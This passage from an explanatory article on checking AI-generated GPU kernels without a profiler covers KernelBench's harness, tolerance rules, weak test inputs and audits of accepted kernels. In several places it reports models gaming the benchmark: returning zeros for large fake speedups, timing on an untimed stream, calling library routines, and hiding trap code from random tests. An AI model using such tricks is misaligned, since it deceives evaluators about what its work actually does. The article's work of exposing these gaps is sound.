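# Checking AI-written GPU and systems code with only tests and timings

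## Generated kernels and what an evaluator sees without a profiler

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor and does one computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks spend most of their running time inside kernels, so a faster kernel lowers the cost of training a model or serving it to users. Writing a good kernel by hand can take a specialist weeks. Language models now write kernels too, and a program called a harness evaluates them. It compiles each candidate, runs it on test inputs, compares the outputs with those of a trusted and usually slow reference implementation, and measures the running time.

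A profiler gives engineers more information by reading the processor's hardware counters or tracing its activity during a run. Engineers often can't use one, for reasons ranging from security policy to cost, so they judge the candidate only by its outputs and end-to-end running times. This is called black-box evaluation, and its reliability depends on a few facts about the machine.

### Threads, memory and the launch queue

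A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and all threads of a kernel execute the same code on different pieces of the data. The programmer groups threads into blocks, and the hardware places each block on one of the chip's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. Each multiprocessor has its own registers and a small amount of fast memory. The matrices are stored in main memory, which is large enough to hold them but much slower to access. All multiprocessors share an L2 cache that sits between them and main memory. Traffic to and from main memory passes through this cache, and data that a recent operation left there is faster to read.

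Much of kernel optimisation is reducing how often data moves to and from main memory. When two operations run as separate kernels, the first writes an intermediate result to memory and the second reads it back. Fusing them into one kernel avoids both the write and the read.

The CPU doesn't wait for the GPU to run a kernel. It puts the launch into a queue (a "stream" in NVIDIA's terminology) and continues with its own program. A timer that starts before the launch and stops right after it therefore measures how long the CPU took to queue the launch. *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a guide from the developers of the Jan chat application, describes the usual fix, which is to put a timing marker (an "event") into the queue before and after the kernel and make the CPU wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the elapsed time.

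### One pass of a harness: KernelBench

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this routine into a benchmark that much of the later work uses. Its 250 tasks are written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product or a convolution. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a fused kernel could merge, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks, including AlexNet.

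Each task is a short file containing a class, Model, that does the computation and serves as the reference, and a function, get_inputs, that produces the data. The language model must return a class, ModelNew, that computes the same thing faster. In the paper's sample task, Model multiplies a 256 by 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 by 256 matrix. The sample answer uses about the simplest kernel possible, in which each thread computes one of the 65,536 output entries by looping over 131,072 products.

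With the settings of the original paper, one pass then goes like this:

1. The harness compiles the candidate. A compile error ends the pass.
2. It draws random inputs and runs both Model and ModelNew on them. It does this five times, with fresh values but always at the one shape that the task file fixes.
3. It compares the two outputs. Shapes must match, and values must agree up to a tolerance, on all five inputs.
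4. It runs the candidate three times to warm up, then 100 times between GPU events, with no other job on the GPU, and takes the mean. It times the PyTorch version in the same way.
5. It divides PyTorch's mean time by the candidate's. A candidate that needs 1 ms where PyTorch needs 2 ms has a speedup of 2.

Ouyang and colleagues chose to test each kernel on five inputs after a trial on 100 generated kernels. In that trial, every kernel that produced wrong values failed all of its tests, whether it was given 5 tests or 100. This is decent evidence against rare random errors, but it doesn't show whether the kernels are correct on other input shapes or other kinds of data.

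The score for a whole benchmark run is fast_p, the fraction of all tasks on which the kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p. Suppose a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 25 of those kernels are faster than PyTorch, including 5 that are more than twice as fast. Its fast_0 is 60%, its fast_1 is 25% and its fast_2 is 5%. The score doesn't depend on how far a kernel exceeds the threshold, so one absurdly large speedup can't dominate the score, but a bogus speedup of 1.1 still counts in full towards fast_1.

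In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 reached a fast_1 of 10%, 24% and 12% on the three levels, and DeepSeek R1 reached 12%, 36% and 2%. Most models got more than 70% of the tasks wrong, many of them because the code crashed. By October 2026, far more kernels were correct. *Less is more* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five optimisation methods on KernelBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 78% and 87% of the kernels were correct. The average speedups (geometric means over the correct kernels) ranged from 1.10 to 1.70. These figures aren't directly comparable with fast_1, but they do change the evaluator's problem. Even a crude check catches many of the failures when most candidates crash, but once most of them compile and return plausible numbers, the errors it can't catch make up a larger share of those that remain.

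The benchmark has changed less than the models. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the Stanford group that maintains it, Scaling Intelligence Lab, mostly repaired tasks. Dozens of the Level 1 and 2 problems had finished within microseconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could obscure differences in speed between kernels. The group enlarged those problems and shrank the longest ones so that they would run for 1 to 15 ms. The ReLU task, which sets negative numbers to zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 ms. The group also repaired tasks whose output hardly depended on the input, and added an optional input generator that draws from distributions other than the normal distribution.

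Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, the UK government's implementation of v0.1, defaulted in April 2026 to 32-bit floating point (fp32), five correctness trials, 100 timed runs, GPU events as the clock and a threshold of p = 1. Unlike the 2025 procedure, it checks the candidate's source text statically before scoring and, since March 2026, runs the evaluation inside a sandbox. The project's own README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* entry as of February 2026, also lists a fourth level with complete Hugging Face models and support for AMD processors. According to the README, the maintainers don't validate anybody's reported results, and users must verify them independently.

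### What a profiler would add

With the methods above, an evaluator learns whether a kernel passed its tests and how long it took to run. A profiler records what happened during the run. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* for Nsight Compute, the company's tool for profiling single kernels, describes a long list of metrics. Four kinds matter most to an evaluator.

Memory traffic is the amount of data that moved at each level, along with the rate at which the caches could supply it. Occupancy is the number of active warps (groups of 32 threads) on a multiprocessor divided by the most it could hold. When occupancy is low, the multiprocessor has little other work to switch to while some threads wait for data. Register spills occur when a thread needs more registers than it can have, so the compiler moves some variables to "local" memory, which despite its name is in main memory and about as slow. Instruction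 statistics give the mix of machine instructions the kernel executed, which shows, for instance, whether it used the chip's special matrix units.

A second tool, Nsight Systems, records the timeline around the kernels. *KForge* (2025), which describes a system that generates programs for several kinds of accelerator, reports that the Nsight Systems trace includes every kernel that ran and every call to cuBLAS and cuDNN, NVIDIA's libraries for linear algebra and neural networks.

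Profiling data helps the model that writes the code, within limits. Wang and colleagues had the same model optimise 48 kernels with and without it. The speedup was 1.20× without any profile and 1.38× with metrics chosen to suit each kernel. Going from four metrics to eight, however, cut the speedup from 1.37× to 1.23×.

An evaluator needs profiler data to see which kernels ran. A hand-written matrix product and a call to cuBLAS can return the same numbers in the same time, but they show up as different kernels in the profiler's list.

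### Why the profiler is missing

The most common obstacle to profiling is permission. In November 2018, NVIDIA responded to research on side-channel attacks, in which one program spies on another through shared hardware, by closing the performance counters to ordinary users. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* page, named after the resulting error message, the restriction began with driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. When a job runs in a container, as is usual on shared machines, an administrator must open access on the host or start the container with extra privileges. According to NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, access is still disabled by default for everyone but administrators.

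Cloud customers rarely have administrator access to the physical machine. *CUDA Kernel Optimization and Counter-Free Performance Analysis for Depthwise Convolution* (2026) lists Kaggle, Google Colab and AWS as platforms that often restrict access to the counters, and it tries to infer the missing information from event timings. The cloud provider Lambda told a customer in a forum thread, *Nvidia Profiling support*, that its virtual machines don't support Nsight Compute. The customer had named two competitors that do, so support varies by provider. *EROICA* (2025), a troubleshooting service for large training clusters, had to get its hardware readings through a separate privileged container because cluster operators usually deny user containers direct access.

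Even with permission to profile, an evaluator may be unable to read some counters. Some can be read by only one tool at a time, and the operator's monitoring may already be using them. Alibaba Cloud's *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* describes this conflict on four of its GPU types and instructs users to turn off the monitoring while they profile. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* list gives device-level metrics, such as traffic on the links between GPUs, as unavailable on virtual GPUs.

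NVIDIA's profilers have a command line and export tables that a program can parse. Other platforms give a harness less data to read. On Apple's GPUs, *KForge* had to work from visual profiling data. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) scored kernels on an Apple M1 Pro by correctness and time on the GPU's clock, and did not include performance counters in the score.

In competitions and leaderboards, the evaluator may be a reader who never uses the machine that runs the kernels. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public leaderboard for kernels used in serving language models. The leaderboard runs submissions on real workloads and reports correctness, latency per workload and the share of kernels above each speedup threshold. Readers can use these results to choose a kernel.

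Of the reasons for not profiling, overhead deserves the most suspicion. Profiling does take extra time, because the GPU can collect only a limited number of metrics in one pass. Nsight Compute therefore runs the kernel again for each further group and restores the memory the kernel overwrote in between. *SpecGen* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured about 26.5 seconds of profiling per round of kernel search on H200 GPUs, and the profiler needs the GPU to itself. But the language model took 523 to 707 seconds per round to write the candidate, so profiling took around 4% of the total, and overhead is a weak reason to skip it in a search of that kind. It is a stronger reason when screening a large stock of finished kernels. Profiling a thousand of them at that rate would occupy a GPU for more than seven hours, whereas 103 runs of a 15 ms kernel take about 1.5 seconds. The limit is tighter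 in live services. *Herschel* (2026), which optimises language-model serving in production, tried sampling the counters online, exceeded its overhead budget, and now keeps instruction-level profiling offline.

### Three questions, and the contract that settles them

With or without a profiler, an evaluator has to check whether the output is right, whether the measured time covers all the work, and whether the candidate did the work the task demands or handed it to something else. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls these semantic correctness, measurement integrity and implementation integrity, and counts a candidate as clean only if it passes on all three.

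Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Checking outputs helps answer the first, and comparing different ways of timing helps answer the second. A black-box evaluator is weakest on the third, because matching outputs can't show whether a library produced them. To check this, Li and colleagues used execution traces and compared the kernels that ran with a list of 23,666 names from cuBLAS and cuDNN. Without traces, an evaluator can still inspect the source code, but KernelBench's *Evaluation* notes describe the project's checker as an experimental set of text patterns.

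What counts as a violation depends on the contract, which is the written statement of valid inputs, required outputs, permitted libraries and what the timing must cover. Li and colleagues describe one task that requires a custom kernel for adding two arrays, and another that requires a custom matrix product but explicitly allows a library routine for the small addition that follows it. Calling that routine is cheating in the first task but allowed in the second. A checker that applies the same rule to both tasks will either reject good answers to the second or accept answers to the first that only call the library.

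Validators err in both directions, accepting bad kernels and rejecting good ones. Li and colleagues audited six validators on 716 candidates. Of the candidates that a validator accepted and the audit reached a verdict on, 52% to 67% failed at least one of the three questions, depending on the validator. Each validator also rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 candidates that passed the audit. The pool included some kernels built as controls, so the 52% to 67% range doesn't estimate how often generated kernels are bad in general.

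KernelBench's contract is vague about which operators a candidate must implement itself. Its original prompt gives the model "complete freedom" to replace some PyTorch operators and leave others unchanged, but the Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed calling PyTorch or cuBLAS operators instead of writing CUDA code as a reward hack. If a Level 2 task consists of a matrix product followed by a ReLU, a candidate that keeps PyTorch's product and writes its own ReLU kernel follows the prompt, but it is unclear whether it also counts as a hack. Evaluators have to decide this before the run because they can't settle it by measurement afterwards.

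Whether specialisation is a fault also depends on the task specification. A KernelBench task specifies the exact input shape that the kernel must handle, so a kernel that works only at that shape is legitimate. Gallego's task specifications require generic behaviour for parameters supplied at run time, so the same shortcut is a fault there. Xing and colleagues record this distinction in a machine-readable contract that marks each tensor dimension as either "const", which means the author may hard-code its value, or "var", which means the kernel must handle any value the workload supplies.

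### A running example: softmax over 4,096 rows

Softmax is a small task that can illustrate most of the problems that follow. It turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. For an entry x in a row with maximum m, the result is exp(x − m) divided by the sum of exp(x′ − m) over all entries x′ of that row. In this example, the input is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in fp32, and the GPU can move 2 TB per second to and from main memory.

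The matrix has 16.8 million entries of 4 bytes each, or 67.1 MB. Any kernel must read it once and write a result of the same size, 134.2 MB in total, which takes at least 67 microseconds. The arithmetic takes little time by comparison. One row is only 16 KB, so a block of threads can keep it on the chip while it finds the maximum, sums the exponentials and divides. A fused kernel can therefore come close to the minimum time. Running the maximum, subtraction, exponential, sum and division as five separate kernels reads the full matrix five times and writes it three times, which takes about 268 microseconds if all that traffic goes to main memory. A legitimate speedup of up to four times is therefore possible if the baseline is the five-kernel version, but PyTorch's built-in softmax is already fused. When a kernel takes only 67 microseconds, even 5 microseconds of launch overhead noticeably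 affects the measurement.

Under the contract, valid inputs are all finite fp32 matrices of this size. The output must match the reference within a stated tolerance. The average entry is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, which will matter when choosing that tolerance. The candidate may use a library to allocate memory but not to compute any step of the softmax. Timing runs from the launch until the whole result is in main memory.

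The first of three candidates doesn't subtract m. Its results are fine on inputs from a standard normal distribution, but a single entry of 89 makes the exponential overflow in fp32 and ruins the row. The second launches its kernel on a different stream from the one being timed, so the harness records only a few microseconds, and the output is correct by the time it is checked. The third calls PyTorch's own softmax. Its outputs are correct and its timing is accurate, so it would be a good answer if the only requirement were a fast softmax.

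## Comparing outputs with a reference, and what the usual test lets through

Two correct kernels usually return slightly different numbers, so a test harness checks that outputs are close to the reference outputs rather than identical to them. A wrong kernel can pass if the tolerance is too loose for the task or if the test inputs never trigger the fault.

### Why two correct kernels return different numbers

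An fp32 number holds about seven significant decimal digits, and the processor rounds the result of every addition to the nearest fp32 number. Near 100 million, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before the addition gives 1.

GPU kernels can add the same numbers in different orders, and each order produces its own rounding errors. To sum a row of 4,096 entries, one kernel may use a single thread to add them from left to right, while another gives 16 entries to each of 256 threads and combines the partial sums in pairs. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026), results may differ in their last bits between releases, and between a CPU and a GPU, even for identical inputs.

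Precision also differs between kernels. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply fp32 matrices in a faster mode called TF32, which reads only the first 10 of the 23 bits that fp32 stores for each input's mantissa (its digits, without the exponent). By default, PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix products and on for convolutions.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate how large the legitimate differences get. The error of a parallel sum of N numbers grows roughly as ε√N, where ε is the relative spacing of fp32 numbers, about 0.00000012. For a million numbers that comes to 0.00012, and they expect several such steps in a row to raise it to about 0.0006.

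### The tolerance rule, and zeros that pass it

The usual rule accepts a candidate if, for every element of the output,

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative tolerance. PyTorch provides this test as the function torch.allclose. KernelBench originally set both tolerances to 0.01. It now sets both to 0.0001 for fp32 and to 0.01 for the 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16.

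The relative term makes the allowed error grow with the size of the reference value. With both tolerances at 0.01, a reference value of 500 allows an error of 5.01. The absolute term is for values near zero, where a purely relative tolerance would allow almost no error. But it also lets an output of 0 pass whenever the reference value is at most atol / (1 − rtol) in magnitude, which is 0.0101 here.

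In the softmax example, the 4,096 weights of a row average 0.00024. If the harness draws its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, as KernelBench does for its softmax task, every exponential lies between 1 and e, so no weight can exceed e/4,096, or 0.00066. With atol = 0.01, a tensor of zeros therefore passes on every draw. With both tolerances at 0.0001, the zeros fail, but an average weight can still be wrong by about 40%.

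The test can give the opposite result with a different input distribution. On standard normal inputs, about 200 of the 16.8 million weights should exceed 0.0101, and any one of them is enough to make the zeros fail.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) checked the first 60 Level 1 tasks of KernelBench for this defect. An output of all zeros passes four of them at the bf16 tolerance and two at the fp32 tolerance.

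| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass at 0.0001 (fp32) | Zeros pass at 0.01 (bf16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum reduction | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Two generated softmax kernels in the team's own results had already passed because of this. The task's rows are 393,216 entries long. One kernel normalised each stretch of 1,024 entries separately, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. Its values were hundreds of times too large, but they were only around 0.001, far below the tolerance. It scored a speedup of 1.741, and the team treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The team investigated it only because no kernel limited by memory traffic could be that much faster.

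KernelBench's static checker flagged neither kernel because it looks for library calls, and these contained none. The models wrote both kernels without a search loop rewarding speed, so the defect can appear without an optimiser. It is also easy to build into a new benchmark. The first draft of Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark included a task whose largest output was 0.0125, barely above the bf16 tolerance.

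*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) tested the same softmax task at the stricter fp32 tolerance, partly by planting bugs in simple, hand-checked kernels. KernelBench accepted a kernel without a necessary barrier (a point where threads wait for one another), a kernel that skipped half of the output positions, and a kernel that stored every value one position too far right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct weights are larger, the skipping kernel was off by up to 0.00077 and the shifted one by up to 0.00065, both more than the same tolerance allows.

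### What random inputs can find

Suppose a bug shows up on 1% of inputs. Each independent test misses it with probability 0.99, so five tests all miss it with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A thousand tests all miss it with probability 0.00004. If every test passes, a thousand tests rule out failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but five tests rule out only those above 45%.

These figures understate how well five tests detect faults, because each draw contains many numbers. The softmax input has 16.8 million entries. If a fault randomly affects one entry in a million and the resulting error exceeds the tolerance, the chance that it goes undetected in a whole draw is about 1 in 20 million. This is probably why Ouyang and colleagues found that wrong kernels failed every test, whether there were 5 tests or 100. More draws mainly help detect faults that depend on a rare property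 of the whole tensor or on the order in which threads run.

Random tests can't expose a bug that is triggered only by inputs outside the sampled distribution, however many inputs they draw. The softmax candidate that doesn't subtract the row maximum fails once an entry reaches 89. Uniform draws between 0 and 1 never reach 89, and a standard normal draw exceeds it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷²². Random testing is no better at catching a deliberate trap. Martínez and Sorensen point out that it is trivial to write a softmax that checks its input for particular hidden values and runs other code when it finds them.

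Averaging can also hide an error that occurs on every random input. Zhang and colleagues describe a hinge loss kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6. The hinge loss multiplies each prediction in a 32,768 by 32,768 matrix by a target of +1 or −1. Each column has its own target, but the kernel applied the targets to the rows. The task returns only the mean over about a billion entries, and with independent random data the correct and incorrect means are almost equal. The kernel passed on the standard inputs and on three rescaled versions of them, with a speedup of 8.3.

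Testing at a single shape can also miss bugs that appear only at other shapes. Many kernels process a row in blocks whose length is a power of two and fill the end of the last block with a padding value. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) shows a generated kernel for the mean of exponentials that padded with 0 before taking the exponential, so every padded position added exp(0) = 1 to the sum. The bug has no effect when the row fills its blocks exactly, as 4,096 entries usually do.

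Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a similar padding bug in a softmax kernel. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with varied shapes and none of 10 tests at regular sizes. All nine kernels with planted bugs, including this one, passed a check at one fixed shape. Sarkar chose the bugs, so nine out of nine isn't an error rate for generated code. Some of the kernels must also have passed partly because the tolerance was very loose. One kernel omits the factor of one half from GELU, an activation function, and so returns twice the correct value. KernelBench's tolerance would reject that on ordinary inputs.

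### Tasks that can't separate good kernels from bad ones

Some tasks have nearly the same answer for every input, so passing them means little. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, reviewed KernelBench before using it. As METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports, its filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks. (The benchmark's maintainers give the number as 43.)

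The filters removed tasks whose outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero, where rounding errors could determine whether a kernel passed. They also removed tasks whose outputs were almost uniform along an axis, and tasks whose outputs hardly changed with the random seed, because a kernel could return one stored answer every time. The patterns they caught included the mean of a softmax, which is always 1/n because the n weights add up to one, and ReLU applied to x − 2, which is zero wherever x is below 2. METR kept some tasks by varying the network's weights or the spread of the inputs, but warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed.

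Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired many of these tasks in version 0.1. In one, a softmax came after a global mean, so it received a single number and always returned 1. The group kept some of the heavy reductions that METR had flagged because real networks use them, for example in classification. That is a fair reason to keep a task in a benchmark, but a realistic operation can still be a poor test of correctness.

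At least three uninformative tasks remained. Zhang and colleagues, who ran their evaluation in May 2026, found that the references for Level 2 tasks 23, 80 and 83 return zero for every input. Task 83 replaces all positive values with 0 and then all negative values with 0. Task 80 reduces each row to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number. Task 23 averages the output of a normalisation step that has already subtracted the mean.

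GPT-5.5 recognised all three identities and returned zeros, which gave speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. Unlike in the softmax task, zeros are the correct answer here, so no comparison of outputs could reject them. Zhang and colleagues excluded the three tasks from their scores.

An evaluator can screen for such tasks before giving them to any model, using only the reference. Zhang and colleagues ran each reference with three random seeds under four input distributions and found that only these three tasks produced the same output in every run. Comparing the largest reference output with atol takes one more line of code and would also catch the softmax problem.

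### Correct kernels that fail

The rule also rejects kernels that compute the right function. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix product to KernelBench's matrix-vector task. Each thread added up its products from left to right, and the kernel failed with a maximum difference of 53.5 from PyTorch's result. For inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each output is roughly 262,000, the sum of about a million products that average one quarter, so the outputs can't be of order one, as Martínez and Sorensen describe them. An rtol of 0.0001 allows an error of about 26 on a number of that size.

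When they switched to Kahan summation, which keeps track of what each addition rounds off, the difference fell to about 0.03, roughly the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers near 262,000. PyTorch's result was therefore close to exact, and the textbook loop was off by about 0.02%. Martínez and Sorensen count this as a wrongful rejection because the algorithm is sound. A user who needs four correct digits could defend the rejection, so the contract has to state the required accuracy.

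Five other failures were due to precision. All were generated matrix products in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, and they failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 but passed at 0.001. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton's matrix instruction uses TF32 by default, which is less precise than fp32. With full fp32 multiplication and no other change, all five passed at the stricter tolerance, but they ran significantly slower.

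A tolerance of 0.0001 is thus too loose for KernelBench's softmax and too strict for some of its matrix products. Zhang and colleagues loosened it to 0.001. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the Level 1 tasks at 0.001 and 83% at 0.0001, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95% and 71%. The stricter setting also raised GPT-5.5's average speedup on that level from 0.90 to 1.25, because the average covers only kernels that pass and the setting mostly removed kernels with large sums, which tend to be slow.

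### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, measured how many errors remain in kernels that had already passed through a pipeline. They used public training data from Dr. Kernel, a system for generating Triton kernels. From its 8,920 records, they selected seven classes of operations, kept the kernels with a recorded speedup, and removed those that had no floating-point inputs or failed because of compilation or tooling problems. This left 2,638 kernels.

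The paper calls these kernels "accepted", but the collection has no column for correctness. A recorded speedup shows only that the pipeline timed the kernel. KernelBench's original test, with both tolerances at 0.01, passes 93.7% of the kernels.

Shah and Shrestha then applied a set of twelve checks, which they call gates. Ten of them fit this collection, and they range from new shapes and extreme values to repeated runs. Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one gate. A total of 1,043 kernels (39.5%) failed in a way that involves no tolerance, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain those failures.

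Most of that figure comes from a single gate, which places infinities and NaNs in the input. Infinity results when a number grows too large for its format. NaN ("not a number") results from an undefined operation such as 0/0, and almost any arithmetic involving a NaN returns NaN. To pass the gate, the candidate's output must have infinities and NaNs in the same positions as the reference's, and 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed.

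The other failures that don't depend on a tolerance are much rarer. The audit found 126 kernels whose output differed between repeated runs, 62 that didn't run, 25 that returned memory shared with another result, and 16 that raised a GPU error, with some overlap. Without the gate for NaN and infinity, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that software versions may have caused some of the 62 failures to run. Leaving out all 62 lowers the figure to 167 of 2,576 kernels, or 6.5%.

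The broader figure of 62.1% is more robust and falls to 42.9% without the same gate. It includes 608 kernels that returned wrong values on more varied inputs, which is a serious fault under most contracts. It also includes 420 that failed at a new shape, which is acceptable if the task has one fixed shape.

KernelBench's test accepted 1,487 kernels that the gates rejected, while only 14 disagreements went the other way. A checker that was merely stricter would also produce one-sided disagreement, because it would accept a subset of what the looser one accepts. Shah and Shrestha are therefore wrong to argue, in support of their result, that such a checker would disagree in both directions. They offer better evidence by tracing 31 disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 to be broken outright and 8 to be wrong depending on the tolerance, and set 7 aside as out of scope.

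The failure rates also depend on the collection. Shah and Shrestha also examined a second collection of 213 CUDA kernels from the company Sakana AI. Excluding failures at lower precision, they found that 20.2% of the kernels failed, mostly because they were tied to one shape. Only one of the 213 returned wrong values in the gate for varied inputs.

### Must a kernel reproduce NaN and infinity?

The share of broken kernels in the Dr. Kernel collection is nearer 40% if turning a NaN into an ordinary number counts as an error, and nearer 9% if it doesn't. A kernel can easily make this change. CUDA's fmaxf returns the larger of two numbers and ignores a NaN, so a ReLU written as fmaxf(x, 0) turns a NaN into 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. The usual test misses the difference because its inputs are finite. Adding a NaN to them wouldn't be enough, because the tolerance rule in its plain form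 is never true for NaN and would reject even a kernel that correctly returns it.

Shah and Shrestha defend the gate against the objection that it tests behaviour nobody asked for. They argue that every kernel in the collection was offered as a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes on a NaN and the replacement returns an ordinary number, the program's behaviour has changed, even if somebody prefers the new behaviour. They grant that a kernel's author may never have intended to support such inputs.

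They also argue that NaNs are useful during training because they reveal bugs. They found two bugs in their own development work, an exponent that overflowed and a badly parametrised decay, because the resulting NaNs spread to where people could see them. If a kernel had turned those NaNs into ordinary numbers, training would have continued on corrupted data. Such values are not rare in GPU code. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) attributes 12.1% of the numerical bugs it collected to NaN or infinity.

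PyTorch guarantees less than the drop-in argument implies. Its documentation warns that finite inputs near the limits of a format may give a finite result on one backend and infinity or NaN on another. For its linear algebra functions, PyTorch guarantees nothing when the inputs contain NaN or infinity, and the call may even crash. A replacement for one of those functions therefore has no defined behaviour to reproduce on such inputs. Shah and Shrestha make a similar allowance for subnormals, the smallest floating-point numbers, which many production kernels deliberately round to zero. They left that gate out of the headline figure as a matter of convention. Including it would have raised the figure from 39.5% to 43.7%.

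Other evaluators differ on whether mishandling edge cases such as NaN counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 fast kernels. For 34 of them, only one model objected, mostly over NaN and similar edge cases, and the paper calls these "arguable correctness issues" rather than deliberate exploits. *LARK* (2026), a tool for proving properties of generated kernels, excludes NaN and positive infinity and treats creating either as a fault. The checker in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) covers every possible input, and it rejected all five attempts by the model GPT-5-fast at a softmax that used fmaxf to find the row maximum. In a standard softmax, that mistake wouldn't show in the output, because the exponential of the NaN entry is still NaN and the sum spreads it to the whole row.

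The choice can decide whether a large speedup counts. GPT-5.5 wrote a cumulative-product kernel that stops processing a row once the running product reaches exactly zero and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. It was 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch, and Zhang and colleagues list it among the remaining hacks. But the shortcut is valid for every finite input, because zero times any finite number is zero. It gives a wrong result only if a NaN or an infinity appears later in the row.

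If the contract is only "replace this PyTorch module", Shah and Shrestha's reading is the safer default wherever PyTorch's behaviour is defined, because the user hasn't agreed to any change. A contract can also limit valid inputs to finite numbers, as in the softmax example. Failing to propagate a NaN from the input is then not a fault, but producing one from finite inputs still is. The candidate that doesn't subtract the row maximum does this when its exponential overflows, because infinity divided by infinity is NaN.

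## Stronger correctness tests, and proofs

An evaluator without a profiler can strengthen the correctness test by changing the reference, the tolerance or the inputs, or by running the kernel more than once. These changes take preparation and GPU time, and most of them make the test reject some correct kernels if the evaluator ignores the contract. A proof can cover every input, but it depends on assumptions that people can check only by testing or reading.

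### A tolerance derived from rounding errors

The reference usually runs in the same precision as the candidate, so its output contains rounding errors too. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models. For one element of a 16-bit (bf16) gradient, the library's kernel returned 0.00146484 and PyTorch returned 0.0018158. Double precision (fp64) gives 0.00146491, so the kernel was almost exact and PyTorch was 24% off, but a test that uses PyTorch as the reference rejects the kernel. In Shi's tests, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of all runs of correct Liger kernels.

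The rounding errors of an fp64 reference are negligible by comparison. The evaluator can then calculate how much error an fp32 kernel may legitimately make. Shah and Shrestha use the formula

atol = 4 · ε · √N · scale

where N is the number of terms in a sum, ε is the relative spacing of fp32 numbers (about 0.00000012) and scale is the size of the values involved. For a sum of 4,096 terms, √N is 64 and the tolerance is about 0.00003 · scale. For values near 1, that is about 330 times stricter than KernelBench's original 0.01.

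The formula would have helped with two of KernelBench's awkward tasks. In the softmax example, the average weight is 0.00024. With that as the scale, the allowed error is about 0.000000007, and the error from an output of all zeros is about 33,000 times larger. In the matrix-vector task, with about a million terms per sum and outputs near 262,000, the formula allows an error of about 128, so the textbook loop, whose error was 53.5, would pass.

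Shah and Shrestha also checked that their thresholds separate correct kernels from wrong ones. In their test of reordered sums, a correct kernel's error was about 0.0000003, the threshold was 0.00003, and wrong kernels had errors of at least 0.0024.

The √N in the formula assumes that rounding errors behave like independent random numbers and partly cancel. If a tensor holds many identical values, the same error can repeat and the total can grow in proportion to N. For 4,096 terms, the worst case is about eight times the derived tolerance, so a correct kernel can fail on such inputs. When a sum mixes positive and negative terms, the result may be close to zero while the rounding error still depends on the size of the terms, so the scale has to be based on the size of the terms rather than the result.

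Shi's tool, numoracle, handles this by calculating a separate tolerance for every output element from the actual input. The user writes a reference that specifies the number format of each intermediate result but not the order of summation. Shi tried the tool on 13 operators from three kernel libraries. It rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct kernels on either of two GPUs, and it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Writing one annotated reference per operator takes the most work. Calibration for a new GPU or compiler version takes less than a minute. On two families of extreme inputs, the tool gave no verdict for 536 of 7,200 correct runs.

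An fp64 reference can also reveal that a task is unusable. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran KernelBench's Level 3 references in fp32 and fp64. For two references, the outputs differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance. In one, a network that feeds softmax output into batch normalisation, the difference was as large as 0.74. The original test compares kernels with the fp32 output, so a kernel may fail these tasks because of PyTorch's rounding errors rather than its own.

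### Tolerances fitted to correct runs

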